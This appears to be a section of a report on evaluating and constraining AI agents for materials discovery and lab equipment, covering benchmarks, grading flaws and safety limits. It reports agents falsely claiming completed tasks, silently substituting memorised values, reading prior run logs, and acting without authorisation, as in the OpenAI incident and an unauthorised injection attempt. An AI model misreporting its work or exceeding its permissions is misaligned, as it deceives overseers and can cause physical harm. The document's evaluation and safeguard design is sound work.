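### Good candidates that the score rejects

Somebody may notice a false positive because it appears on the list of candidates, but a good material with a bad score usually goes unnoticed. In *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026) looked for such materials where a score and human experts disagreed.

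They studied flat bands. In a crystal, an electron's energy normally depends on its momentum, and plotting one against the other gives curves called bands. In a flat band, the energy hardly changes with momentum, so the electrons move slowly and affect one another more strongly. This can lead to magnetism or unusual superconductivity if the band lies close to the Fermi level, the energy up to which electrons fill the available states.

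The numerical score includes a band only if at least half of its sampled points lie within 0.2 eV of the Fermi level. It then measures how much the energy varies among those points. A crystal with no such band fails completely, even if one of its bands is perfectly flat over a third of the plot.

Ten experts each judged the same 200 pairs of band plots. Leaving out ties, the majority agreed with the score on 83% of pairs. The rest could have been mistakes, so Okabe and colleagues checked whether the experts departed from the score independently. If two experts each depart from it on 20% of pairs at random, they should disagree with each other on

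0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of pairs

For 44 of the 45 pairs of experts, the actual disagreement was lower than this kind of calculation predicts. Okabe and colleagues report that the excess agreement remains after they account for the difficulty of judging some plots, which could also have produced it. In a larger set of 3,504 judgements, they estimate that about 5% were slips, while 21% of the votes collected differed from the score. The experts apparently share a standard that the score doesn't include.

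Okabe and colleagues trained a second score on these choices and used it to steer a crystal generator. A rater who did not know which structures came from the steered generator preferred them in 65% of comparisons, excluding ties. They ranked higher by the original score in 57%. The two scores agreed fairly well on the flattest bands. Of the 398 structures in the top 5% by the original score, 77 were also in the top 5% by the learned score, compared with about 20 expected by chance.

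But the original score rejected outright 221 of the 796 structures that the learned score put in its top tenth. One structure of this general type is KCo<sub>2</sub>As<sub>2</sub>, a known compound whose band is flat along only one direction. Earlier researchers linked that band to the compound's unusual magnetic behaviour. Another known compound, CoGa, has a band that flattens over a short stretch near the Fermi level. Okabe and colleagues say that ordinary screening would discard both. Their generator also proposed new candidates, including Zr<sub>2</sub>Co<sub>2</sub>As<sub>2</sub>, which the original score rejects and the learned score puts in its top 14%.

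This is good evidence that the score is too narrow, but weaker evidence that the experts' choices lead to better materials. The two known compounds show that the learned score can recover interesting cases, but nobody has made the new candidates, and Okabe and colleagues say that a partly flat band does not guarantee strong effects. The learned score is also a proxy, so a generator that optimised it hard enough would probably find plots that score well but that no expert would choose.

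The same method did well at a task closer to the laboratory. Okabe and colleagues paired crystals that chemists have made with crystals that exist only in databases of calculations. On 2,989 new pairs, the learned score picked the crystal that someone had made 87% of the time, compared with 74% for choosing the crystal closer to the hull. As with the synthesizability models in the previous section, part of the 87% may reflect chemists' habits.

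They also steered the generator toward crystals whose heat-carrying vibrations reach higher frequencies, which usually means better heat conduction. The steered crystal beat the unsteered one in 75% of 600 comparisons, with invalid structures counted as losses. Steering would suggest candidates for the dielectric with little computation, but frequency predicts conductivity only loosely. In pairs of known materials with noticeably different conductivities, the one with the higher frequency conducted heat better 82% of the time.

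Prakash and colleagues found structures that a score wrongly accepts, while Okabe and colleagues looked for ones that it wrongly rejects. Adding guards helps only with wrongly accepted structures, and strict guards may discard more good materials. If an agent reports only its highest-scoring candidates, its users also can't notice the good ones it missed. Each report could include a small sample of rejected candidates on which a second score or an expert disagrees with the first score. Checking ten of these with DFT would take little computation compared with the search, and would give some idea of how many good candidates the score wrongly rejects.

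## How can an agent be tested before its designs are built?

Most tests of design agents run entirely on a computer, because a developer can repeat them hundreds of times for the price of a few experiments. These tests can show that an agent knows some chemistry, operates its tools correctly or searches efficiently, but somebody has to make some of the designs to find out how often they work.

| Kind of test | What the agent does | What a good score shows | What it leaves open |
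|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with known answers | Answers from memory or by reasoning | It knows the field | Whether it can apply that knowledge to a new material |
| Tool-use tasks | Turns a request into commands | It can operate the software or machine | Whether its plan is a good one |
| Simulated discovery campaigns | Proposes candidates, sees computed results and tries again | It searches efficiently | Whether the simulator is right |
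| Blind prediction followed by experiment | Commits to candidates before anyone makes them | How often its candidates work | How it would do with other kinds of material |

Predictions can also be tested blind without making new samples. The Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre has run blind tests for organic crystals since 1999. The organisers collect structures that chemists have measured but not yet published, and teams try to predict each one from a diagram of the molecule. This is much cheaper than testing new designs, but it covers only materials that somebody already thought worth making.

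### Answering questions and reading papers

Song, Lu and colleagues, in *Supplementary Information for "Evaluating LLMs in Scientific Discovery"*, report results on questions from 43 research situations, such as interpreting a diffraction pattern or predicting whether a porous crystal survives contact with water. GPT-5 did best of 11 models, with an average accuracy of 66%, and GPT-4o scored 49%. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones would probably do better.

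The models tended to do badly on the same situations. On 62 of 86 especially difficult questions, all five models given these questions were wrong. A second language model is therefore a fairly weak check on the first.

An agent must also read the literature accurately. Many tests of this skill supply cleaned-up text or a fixed collection of documents. *The Reliability Gap in Agentic Evidence Verification for Materials Science* instead tested agents on the original PDFs of 200 superconductor papers and the live web. The agents often found the right material or property, but did not reliably extract exact values or link correct answers to sources that supported them.

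In a search for new materials, a wrong critical temperature can put a known superconductor on the list of failures. If the temperature is correct but the cited source is wrong, the user can't check it.

### Operating a deposition tool

Atomic layer deposition builds a film roughly one layer of atoms at a time. The reactor releases a gas that sticks to the surface until no binding sites remain, flushes out the excess, then releases a second gas that reacts with the first. For aluminium oxide, the gases are usually trimethylaluminium and water. Chipmakers use the method for very thin insulating films, so an agent that designs dielectrics may well have to use it.

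*Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026) reviews three tests of language models on this method. In one, seven experts graded answers to 70 questions. Of the three models tested, only GPT-4o gave answers good enough to study in detail, and its answers were less accurate when the questions were more specific.

In another test, nine models were given the configuration of a real reactor and had to write the commands to grow a film. Some requests named the gases ("Grow ten cycles of TMA/water"), so the model only had to translate the request into commands. Others named the film ("Grow ten cycles of alumina"), so the model also had to choose the gases. A perfect score is 1.

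| Model | Gases named | Only the film named |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| o1 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.80 | 0.39 |

Models lost points for badly formatted commands, wrong gas channels or wrong numbers. They did worse on processes that rarely appear in the literature and on counterintuitive chemistry, such as using an oxidising gas to grow a pure metal. This is a concern for design agents because a new material has no literature of its own. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse than the older Claude Sonnet 4, so a laboratory should repeat such a test whenever it changes the model.

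The grader compared each command with a target answer, so nobody had to run the reactor. That makes the test cheap and safe, but the grader could mark down a workable recipe that the developers had not thought of.

In the last test, an agent controlled a simulated reactor and looked for the shortest gas exposures that still gave full growth. It almost always reported success, and growth was close to its maximum. But the exposure times varied widely over ten runs, even from the same starting point, which a single run would not have shown. Getting full growth is the easier part of the task, because any sufficiently long exposure gives it. The agent did that part reliably, but it did not reliably find the shortest exposures.

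Yanguas-Gil recommends testing an agent first on expert-graded questions, then on larger question sets, single commands, choices of process and finally a simulated tool. This order seems sensible because many failures show up before anyone risks damaging a reactor.

### MADE: fifty guesses at a stable compound

Malik, Doherty and colleagues (2026), in *MADE*, built a test for the search itself. The agent receives a few elements, such as aluminium, lithium and vanadium, and a list of their known compounds. It then has 50 turns:

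1. The agent proposes one crystal.
2. An interatomic potential relaxes the crystal and returns its energy.
3. The program adds the crystal to the convex hull and tells the agent how far above the hull it lies.

A proposal counts as a discovery if it is within 0.1 eV per atom of the hull, is missing from the starting list and differs from the agent's earlier proposals. The program reduces crystals to their smallest repeating block before comparing them, so the kind of repeated submissions that inflated counts in Material Discovery Bench would not raise the count here.

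The 50 evaluations stand in for DFT calculations or experiments, which are expensive. Everything the agent does between them is free, including calls to a less accurate potential. Besides the share of proposals that are discoveries, Malik and colleagues use two comparisons with a baseline:

- enhancement factor = agent's discoveries ÷ baseline's discoveries, after the same number of evaluations
- acceleration factor = baseline's evaluations ÷ agent's evaluations, for the same number of discoveries

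One measure of an agent's performance is the area under the curve of its discoveries over time, scaled so that 1 is perfect. An agent that makes 20 discoveries in its first 20 turns and none afterwards scores 0.64, while one that makes all 20 in its last 20 turns scores 0.16.

The main results average 30 sets of three to five metallic elements, with five runs on each.

| Method | Share of proposals that were discoveries | Enhancement factor | Acceleration factor |
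|---|---|---|---|
| Random compositions, atoms placed at random | 12% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.1 picks compositions, atoms placed at random | 12% | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Random compositions, the generator Chemeleon builds crystals | 19% | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.1 picks compositions, Chemeleon builds crystals | 26% | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Chemeleon builds 1,024 crystals, a potential ranks them | 39% | 5.3 | 6.4 |
| GPT-5.1 as an agent with all these tools | 40% | 6.0 | 5.4 |

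The agent clearly beats random search, but it is about level with a fixed pipeline that contains no language model. The agent's 20 or so discoveries per run covered about 11 compositions and about 10 types of crystal symmetry, while the pipeline's covered 19 compositions and about 3 types of symmetry. A chemist looking for compounds to make would probably prefer the pipeline's wider range of compositions, because at most one structure of each composition can be the most stable, and heating may turn the others into it.

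The agent's share of discoveries rose from 40% to 46% when Malik and colleagues removed the potential it used for ranking, so the potential had apparently led it to worse choices. They also write that performance improves with more reasoning steps and falls without information about crystal structure, but their table barely supports this. The share was 40% with 5, 10 or 20 steps, and 41% without the structural information.

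Planning by a language model helped most with materials made of five elements, where there are far more compositions to try. Its results also declined less when Malik and colleagues tightened the threshold from 0.1 to 0.01 eV, which is smaller than the ranking potential's typical errors. Outside metals, the agent beat the pipeline on halides (82% to 68%) and on compounds of sulfur, selenium and tellurium (49% to 41%), but did worse on oxides (40% to 50%), which include many of the dielectrics in chips.

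MADE's discoveries are only computed, and with a potential instead of DFT. Its starting list leaves out every crystal with more than 20 atoms in its repeating unit, so some "new" compounds may already be known, and the missing phases can make other candidates look more stable than they are. MADE tests only for stability, so an agent could do well without being able to find a good dielectric. Developers can replace the potential with DFT or an experiment, which would make the test slower but much more informative.

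### Worlds with invented laws

In MADE, a language model can use information about real elements from its training. Rowstron and Chadha (2026) prevented this in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* by inventing worlds whose laws differ from ours. They work at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, which also published the study as *An AI Scientist Benchmark* (2026).

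The agent Albert divides the work among several roles, including one that proposes hypotheses, one that chooses which to test and one that runs the experiment on simulated instruments. Albert had up to 24 hours to work out about five hidden rules in each of five worlds. It found all five rules of the chemistry world with GPT-5.5 and two with Gemini 3.5 Flash. In each of the ecology, genetics and physics worlds, it found no more than three rules with either model.

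This is good evidence against the view that language models can only repeat rules they have read. But the scoring is generous. Rowstron and Chadha kept the best of three runs, so a model that fully solves a world in a third of its runs would get full marks about 70% of the time. They also did not penalise false rules, though they plan to penalise false claims in later versions.

A second test resembles alloy design. Albert chooses the amounts of 40 ingredients, and each experiment returns noisy readings of hardness, conductivity and two other properties. Albert loses points for experiments after the first 15. The final score uses the true quality, so an agent that trusts one lucky reading does badly. For example, if 100 alloys all had a true quality of 60 and the noise had a standard deviation of 5, the best reading would average about 72.5.

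Letting Albert write its own code or remember strategies from earlier runs helped surprisingly little. When allowed to write code, Gemini 3.1 found the best alloys on average but used about 159 experiments per run, compared with 35 for GPT-5.4. At $300 per experiment, a run would cost about $47,700 with Gemini 3.1 and $10,500 with GPT-5.4, so which agent is better depends on how much a slightly better alloy is worth.

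In early runs, some agents looked for the logs of previous attempts instead of experimenting. Rowstron and Chadha don't regard this as cheating, because old logs are useful evidence and nothing had ruled them out. But reading them meant the runs were no longer independent, so the researchers isolated each run. A real laboratory would usually want its agent to read old logs, though not while testing whether the agent can make discoveries without them.

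### When the grader and the agent share a source

AGAPI, a platform developed mainly at Johns Hopkins University, connects language models to 28 materials tools. In *AGAPI-Agents*, Lee, Ely and colleagues (2025) asked the platform's agent for the band gaps of 60 hypothetical compounds, created by swapping elements in known crystals. The average error was 0.003 eV, far smaller than the error of any practical calculation.

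The error is near zero because the same surrogate, ALIGNN, supplied both the agent's answers and the reference values. A perfect score shows that the agent sent the right structure to the tool and copied the result correctly. This is useful to know, but the error would still be near zero if ALIGNN were wrong about every compound.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge the circularity, and another of their tests gives a better idea of the real error. For 53 familiar materials, the agent copied band gaps exactly from a DFT database, and these differed from the measured values by about 0.5 eV on average, over 150 times the error in the circular test. ALIGNN learned from similar calculations, so its error for unfamiliar compounds is probably at least as large.

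A milder version of the problem arises when a language model grades its own work. For *VerifiedLab* (2026), GPT-5 mini extracted data from 10,258 papers on perovskite solar cells. The reported accuracy is the average of verdicts from two judges, GPT-5 mini itself and o3. If GPT-5 mini misread a table during extraction, it may well misread it again as a judge. o3 would catch some of these errors, but comparing the two verdicts does not reveal mistakes that both judges make.

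An agent's own report of success is even weaker evidence. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which an agent claimed to have completed all eight of its tasks, but verification confirmed none of them. The agent's claims matched the verified results once the developers required it to pass independent checks.

Graders can also penalise good behaviour. When Lee and colleagues repeated four workflows ten times each, 35 of the 40 runs succeeded. In some of the failures, the agent stopped to ask the user for clarification. Such questions are annoying if the request was clear, but a grader that always counts them as failures rewards agents for guessing.

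### Memorised answers

A language model can get a material's properties right because they were in its training data. In the AGAPI tests, giving the model tools increased the average error of its band gaps for familiar materials by 40% relative to experiment, because the tools returned DFT values while the model could recall measured ones. Nearly all of these materials appear in at least a thousand publications.

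For the 60 hypothetical compounds, the band gaps predicted by the model without tools differed from ALIGNN's by 1.25 eV on average. Its answers clustered near the textbook band gap of the original crystal, whatever elements Lee and colleagues had swapped in. A developer who tested only familiar materials might conclude that the agent doesn't need its tools, even though a search for new materials would fail without them.

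Agents can also answer from memory without saying so. For 13 superconductors, the critical temperatures the agent reported differed from the database values it had retrieved by 3.6 kelvin on average, partly because it sometimes substituted a remembered value. The remembered values were often more accurate, but a user who thinks they were calculated would wrongly expect the same accuracy for a compound nobody has measured.

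Testers can get around this by using invented compounds, invented laws, or measurements published after the model's training data ends. Interatomic potentials have a similar problem. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Anubhav Jain of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory notes that their training sets are now so extensive that it is hard to find truly unfamiliar materials to test them on.

A developer can also ask the agent about materials that don't exist. Lee and colleagues wrote 30 such questions. The model invented a property in eight answers without tools and in one with them. The improvement is probably real, but 12 of the 30 answers with tools were too vague to classify, so the true rate with tools may be higher than one in 30.

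### Weak baselines

How good an agent looks can depend on what it is compared with. The agent has an enhancement factor of 6.0 over MADE's baseline, which places atoms at random in a box whose size does not depend on how many atoms it holds. When the same agent is compared with the pipeline that ranks Chemeleon's crystals, the ratio of discoveries is 40% to 39%, or about 1.03.

Even the ratio of 6.0 is higher than the totals suggest, since 40% is only 3.3 times 12%. This is probably because Malik and colleagues averaged ratios from different sets of elements. Suppose the baseline makes 10 discoveries in one set and 1 in another, while the agent makes 20 and 10. The ratios are 2 and 10, which average 6, but the agent has made only 30 discoveries to the baseline's 11, a ratio of 2.7. Sets in which the baseline finds almost nothing therefore dominate the average.

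A stronger baseline takes known crystals and swaps in chemically similar elements, as chemists have done for decades. Nathan Szymanski and Christopher Bartel compared such methods with several generative models in 2025. Swapping elements produced new, stable structures more often than the generative models did, although many of the results closely resembled known compounds. The generative models were better at proposing new types of structure. A score that counts only new, stable crystals would not reflect that advantage.

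Agents should also be compared with specialised optimisers. In the dispute over Google's chip placement, well-tuned simulated annealing was hard for a much newer method to beat. Rowstron and Chadha included an optimiser they had written for the alloy task with full knowledge of the problem. They point out that an agent may still be worth using when the goal or the instruments change during the work, which a fixed optimiser cannot handle. A test would have to include such a change to show this.

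### Five problems without a yes or no

Discovered Materials had to define success for its five prize problems. Advaith Sridhar, a co-founder, told Fernholz that mathematics has specific definitions and yes-or-no answers, while materials science problems are harder to specify. A computer can check every step of a formal proof.

To award the prize for a better version of DFT fairly, for example, the judges would have to name the properties to be compared, limit the computing and keep some of the test compounds secret. A new functional might beat r2SCAN on formation energies but do worse on band gaps, or be more accurate but take a hundred times as much computing. It might also have been fitted to the compounds the judges use.

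Explanations are even harder to judge. Felipe Jornada, a Stanford professor who helped write the problems, says materials scientists observe phenomena they cannot explain. Two theories may fit all existing measurements equally well, and the best way to choose between them is to test their predictions of a measurement nobody has made yet. That can require new samples and months of laboratory work.

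The company asked academics to define the problems, and Sridhar describes the approach as deciding how to verify a solution before anyone proposes one. He also expects to have industrially useful materials in less than a year. That forecast would be easier to check if the company named the intended use and the required properties now.

### A test with real samples

Suppose a chipmaker wants to know whether an agent chooses better heat-conducting dielectrics than a pipeline without a language model. A fair test could work as follows:

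1. The chipmaker fixes the target before the search starts. A candidate succeeds if a film 100 nanometres thick, grown at no more than 400 °C, has a measured thermal conductivity above 20 watts per metre-kelvin and a permittivity below 10. A candidate that does not form counts as a failure.
2. The agent and the baseline get the same databases, computing time and human help. Somebody who wants the baseline to win should tune it.
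3. Each method gives its candidates and recipes to a third party before anyone makes a sample. The third party removes near-copies, seals both lists, and mixes them together with a few known materials as controls.
4. An independent laboratory makes the candidates in random order without knowing which method proposed them. It tries the same number of recipes for each. If it can't make the known materials either, its other failures mean little.
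5. The laboratory publishes every result, including failed recipes.

Sealing the lists stops a developer from quietly dropping poor candidates once results come in. The independent laboratory guards against people seeing what they hope to see in a diffraction pattern. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) argues that such checks will matter more as one laboratory's agents start to use another's results, because an error could then spread.

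The number of candidates depends on the difference the chipmaker wants to detect. Suppose 10% of the baseline's candidates succeed and 30% of the agent's. With ten candidates from each, the agent would tie or lose about one time in five through bad luck. The usual standard is a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number needed from each method is then about

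(1.96 × √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8) + 0.84 × √(0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7))² ÷ (0.3 − 0.1)² ≈ 62

where 0.2 is the average of the two rates. The laboratory would have to make 124 candidates and could expect about 6 successes from the baseline and 19 from the agent. If earlier work had already established the 10% rate, 25 candidates from the agent alone would be enough, with six or more successes as the passing mark. That shortcut is risky, because the earlier rate may come from easier materials or a more skilled laboratory.

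These figures also hold only if each candidate succeeds or fails independently. Sixty-two variations on one crystal might all fail for the same reason, so testing them would provide little more evidence than testing one. The third party should therefore limit how many candidates come from one family, and the list should include candidates from several runs of the agent.

With up to three recipes each, 124 candidates would require up to 372 syntheses. The A-Lab tried 353 recipes in 17 days, so a robotic laboratory could make this many attempts if the materials were powders. At $300 each, the syntheses would cost about $112,000. Growing films and measuring how they conduct heat would take longer and cost more.

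If successes are rarer, the test quickly becomes impractical. Telling a 1% success rate from a 3% one takes about 770 candidates from each method. The chipmaker could first compare how often each method's proposed compounds form at all. Because this happens more often, the comparison would need fewer samples, but it wouldn't show which method finds better dielectrics.

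## What limits should apply when an agent runs equipment or designs sensitive materials?

An agent with access to a laboratory can cause harm in three ways. It may propose a dangerous experiment because it has missed a hazard. It may act outside its authority, for example by using an instrument without permission. Or it may do what its user asks when the user wants something harmful. These problems need different controls. A temperature limit on a furnace can stop a careless recipe, but it can't prevent the design of a nerve agent on a computer.

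### Do language models recognise laboratory hazards?

Some of the recipes that agents submitted to Material Discovery Bench would have been dangerous to follow, although nobody had asked for anything dangerous. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested how well 19 models of the GPT-4o generation recognise such dangers, using 765 multiple-choice questions based on American workplace-safety rules and 404 laboratory situations with hidden hazards. GPT-4o got up to 86.55% of the text-only multiple-choice questions right, but when the models had to name the hazards in a situation themselves, none scored above 70%. That task is closer to an agent's work, because an agent has to identify hazards without a list of answers to choose from.

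GPT-4o-mini scored highest at naming hazards (67.85%), apparently because it wrote longer lists. When Zhou and colleagues required every model to name the same number of hazards, it fell behind the larger GPT-4o. On average, the models did worst at foreseeing how someone might operate the equipment incorrectly (53%), which is worrying if an agent is to run equipment.

*LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on pictures from a robot's cameras. In 164 tasks at a workbench, sink or fume hood, the model had to spot what was unsafe, predict what could go wrong and plan what to do. The robot was supposed to carry out a harmless task, double-check a low-risk one, stop and alert a person to a moderate hazard, and refuse a task with a serious hazard.

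Humans scored 87.3 out of 100 for safety, while GPT-5.2 scored 53.7, the highest of the models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, even though it answered 76.4% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Humans correctly judged hazards at the two most dangerous levels 94.5% of the time, compared with 77.1% for Gemini 3 Pro and 67.1% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 helped write the tasks, which may have given it an advantage. Current models would probably do better, but a model that matched the humans would still misjudge about one in 18 of these serious hazards.

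Asking a model to check its own work helps only somewhat. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's AutoLabs turns a chemist's request into instructions for a robot, then has its language model review them. According to R&D World's *PNNL's self-correcting AI AutoLabs still needs an expert in the loop*, reviews without a checklist were better at catching wrong amounts of chemicals but could add unnecessary water. That may have been harmless there, but some chemicals react violently with water. AutoLabs also has a person review the instructions before the robot runs them. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) argues that safety cannot depend solely on one generative model approving another.

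### Acting without permission

In 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing reached real outside systems without permission, as the company described in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. A laboratory agent may also have access to instruments and chemicals, so its developers have to decide in advance what it may use.

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to limit an agent that runs laboratory equipment, tried in Toronto. The agent drafts limits for a series of measurements, including the method, the number of injections into the instrument and the samples the agent may use. A researcher approves these limits once and separately switches on the agent's access. The agent can then choose and submit measurements without asking again. It never commands the instrument directly, because each request must first pass checks in the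 agent's own software, the laboratory's database and the instrument's computer.

Chemists prepared 28 samples, most of them attempts to make a dye with different oxidants, and the agent analysed which had worked. The checks refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls. Only one was an attempt to act without authority, when the agent tried to inject a sample before the researcher had switched on its access. After the refusal, it posted the request for the researcher to see. The other 11 were duplicate requests or scheduling conflicts, such as submitting a sample that was already in the queue. The checks therefore caught ordinary mistakes, but the campaign did not test them against an agent that was trying to get around them.

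The agent stayed within its limits, but the researcher changed one of them without going through the approval process. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for every sample to be measured and raised the maximum from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went straight into the database. It did no harm, and the campaign used only 20 injections. But anyone with write access to that record could change a limit the same way, including an agent that gained such access. A laboratory should provide a quick, official way to amend limits so that busy people don't bypass the approval process.

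### Limits that the agent cannot change

The most reliable limits, such as hardware interlocks, do not depend on software. An interlock stops a machine from operating unless some condition holds, just as a microwave oven won't run with its door open. If a pressure switch cuts the power to a gas valve, an agent can't open the valve even with full access to the lab's software.

Software can add narrower limits that suit the experiment. *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026) describes a system called PhysKit, in which the user and the agent define an allowed range for every instrument setting. A fixed program then rejects any experiment outside those ranges. The limits are values that the equipment can sustain, not the highest it can briefly withstand. The program also rejects an experiment with a missing setting instead of filling in a default, which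 is sensible because a default that is safe for one chemical may be dangerous for another. A person should approve the final ranges, though, or the agent could end up setting its own limits.

A list of approved chemicals helps but is not enough, because two chemicals on it may react violently with each other. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) therefore describes checking chemical compatibility, container volumes and stirring speeds before each run.

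A fixed maximum can also fail if a furnace is heating so fast that it overshoots. *Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes a *control barrier function*, which restricts how fast a machine may approach a limit. For a furnace at temperature *T* with a maximum of *T*<sub>max</sub>, a simple version is

heating rate ≤ *γ* × (*T*<sub>max</sub> − *T*)

where *γ* sets how cautious the controller is. With a maximum of 300 °C and a *γ* of 0.1 per minute, the furnace may heat by 10 °C per minute at 200 °C, but by only 1 °C per minute at 290 °C. If the agent requests a faster rate, the controller substitutes the nearest one that it allows.

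A furnace with a 300 °C limit can reach 320 °C if its sensor reads 20 degrees too low. Furnaces therefore often have a separate cut-off switch with its own sensor, and a laboratory should keep that switch when it adds more capable software.

*Safe-SDL* also treats each laboratory operation like a database transaction. The software reserves the equipment, simulates the operation, checks the simulated result against the limits, runs the operation and confirms the outcome. If any step fails, it aborts and records why. Unlike a database transaction, however, a laboratory operation may be impossible to reverse once it has started, as when two powders are mixed. That is a good reason to require a person's approval before any irreversible step.

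Safety checks can also help a robot complete its task. *LabGuard* (2026) turns written laboratory rules into checks that run while a robot works. In a pouring task with a deliberately poor controller, the full set of checks cut the violation rate from 2.8 to 0.6 and raised the share of successful attempts from 10% to 40%. Preventing accidents helps with the task because a robot that knocks over its container also fails to pour. Some violations still occurred, so such checks can't replace interlocks.

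Agents will probably gain access to more equipment soon. In August 2026, Anthropic released a preview of the Model Hardware Standard, a shared way for agents to operate devices such as microscopes and robotic arms. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic MHS Lets AI Agents Control Machines, Raising Security Questions* explains that the standard gives agents structured information about each device's physical limits. This should help an agent plan a sensible experiment, but knowing a limit doesn't by itself prevent the agent from exceeding it.

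The laboratory also needs records that the agent cannot edit. *Big Brains, Tiny Board* (2026), which describes an agent that runs a camera for monitoring fruit flies, recommends keeping protected copies of the original images and reviewing any change to the code that produces measurements. The prototype does neither yet, but it has a fixed program that keeps measuring if the agent fails and a signal that alerts a person if the system stops reporting.

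### A precursor that ignites in air

Trimethylaluminium, the precursor for the aluminium oxide films in the previous section, catches fire on contact with air and reacts violently with water. In atomic layer deposition, the vacuum keeps air out, and flushing the chamber between doses of the two gases keeps them from mixing. Tests reviewed by Yanguas-Gil show that language models can already write the commands for this process.

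Suppose an engineer lets an agent grow aluminium oxide on silicon at 150 to 300 °C, with at least five seconds of flushing between gases and at most 2,000 cycles in total. With these invented limits, the software might respond as follows:

| Request | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Grow 1,000 cycles at 200 °C | Runs | Every setting is within its approved range |
| Repeat at 250 °C with a shorter pulse of precursor | Runs | It is still within range and uses less precursor |
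| Grow a film at 320 °C | Waits for a person | The tool can reach this temperature, but nobody has approved it for this work |
| Use ammonia instead of water to make aluminium nitride | Waits for a person | Ammonia is toxic, and someone must check that the exhaust system can handle it |
| Open the chamber after a failed flush | Waits for a person | Precursor may remain inside, and letting in air is irreversible |
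| Run without stating a flushing time | Refused | The agent must supply the missing value |
| Open the precursor and water valves together | Refused | Water could flow back into the precursor line |
| Turn off the leak detector | Refused | No experiment needs this |

A person can approve a pending request, but nobody can approve a refused one through the agent's interface. To turn off the leak detector for maintenance, an engineer would have to go to the tool, empty the precursor line and follow the normal procedure. An interlock should also prevent the two valves from opening together, in case the software fails to block that request.

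The software has to count cycles across the whole campaign. Each cycle adds about 0.1 nanometres of aluminium oxide, so a film 100 nanometres thick takes about 1,000 cycles, and the limit of 2,000 covers two films. If the software checked only the size of each request, the agent could grow ten films by requesting them one at a time.

Some dangers arise without a request. For example, if the pressure stays high after a pulse, air may be leaking into the chamber. The tool should then close its valves and alert a person without waiting for the agent to interpret the reading. The agent should not be able to restart the tool.

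The emergency stop on a deposition tool should leave the exhaust fan running, and the gas valves should spring shut when they lose power. *Big Brains, Tiny Board* recommends that a person always be able to reach the instrument and unplug it. This is fine for a camera, but cutting all power to a deposition tool could also stop the fan. Liu and colleagues built an emergency stop for their agent but have not yet tested it in a campaign.

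The engineer can extend the agent's authority in stages. At first, the agent might only propose runs for a person to start. After 20 uneventful runs, it could start its own within narrow ranges, which the engineer could later widen. The agent should return to the first stage for each new chemical, because a good record with aluminium oxide is weak evidence of how it would handle ammonia. It should also return there for each new version of its language model.

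### How often should a person approve?

*Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, a policy review, recommends that people who understand an experiment approve every plan and all the code, and take responsibility for running it safely. It also recommends that the software then prevent anyone from changing the plan. *Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy* (2024) also puts safeguards first, and calls for better-aligned agents and regulation of their users. In *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026), the synthetic biologist Julius Lucks questions whether AutoDNA, a Shanghai laboratory where agents plan and run DNA experiments, has enough human oversight.

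The main argument against requiring a person to approve every run is that it removes the speed that justifies an automated laboratory. Forlini (2026) describes the appeal of microscopes that search for a molecule at all hours without a person present. Suppose each deposition run takes four hours. A tool that never stops can complete 42 runs a week. If a person who works from nine to five on weekdays must approve each one, the tool can start runs at nine, one and five o'clock, which makes 15 a week. The person could approve a whole weekend's runs on Friday if they were already planned, but an agent that chooses each experiment using the last result can't plan them all in advance.

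Frequent approval may also protect people less than it seems to. Only one of the Toronto agent's 465 tool calls was an attempt to act without authority, and a researcher approving every call would have had to spot it among the rest. People who see hundreds of harmless requests in a row tend to stop reading them carefully. *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* suggests symbols and short plain-language summaries to make reviews easier, which would help if there weren't too many reviews. *Automated Laboratory Security Tiers* warns that human oversight may not scale as laboratories handle more work, because automation is meant to minimise human labour.

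As a compromise, Liu and colleagues approve limits on what the agent can do instead of approving each experiment. The agent's longest stretch without a message from a researcher was nearly eight and a half hours, during which it submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results. This saved researchers time, but the task was fairly safe because people had already mixed the chemicals and the agent only measured what they had made.

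Limits can affect how efficiently an agent searches, as well as how safely. In simulated repeats, when the agent could measure all 28 samples, it worked through them in order and reached the best one on the 21st injection. With tighter limits, it usually reached it around the seventh. Liu and colleagues ran the unrestricted version only once, but the result suggests that a tight limit doesn't have to make an agent less effective.

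Approving limits in advance seems right for familiar, reversible steps, but a person should review new chemicals and irreversible steps each time. Limits set in advance depend on somebody foreseeing the hazards, whereas a chemist who reads each plan may notice a danger that no rule covers.

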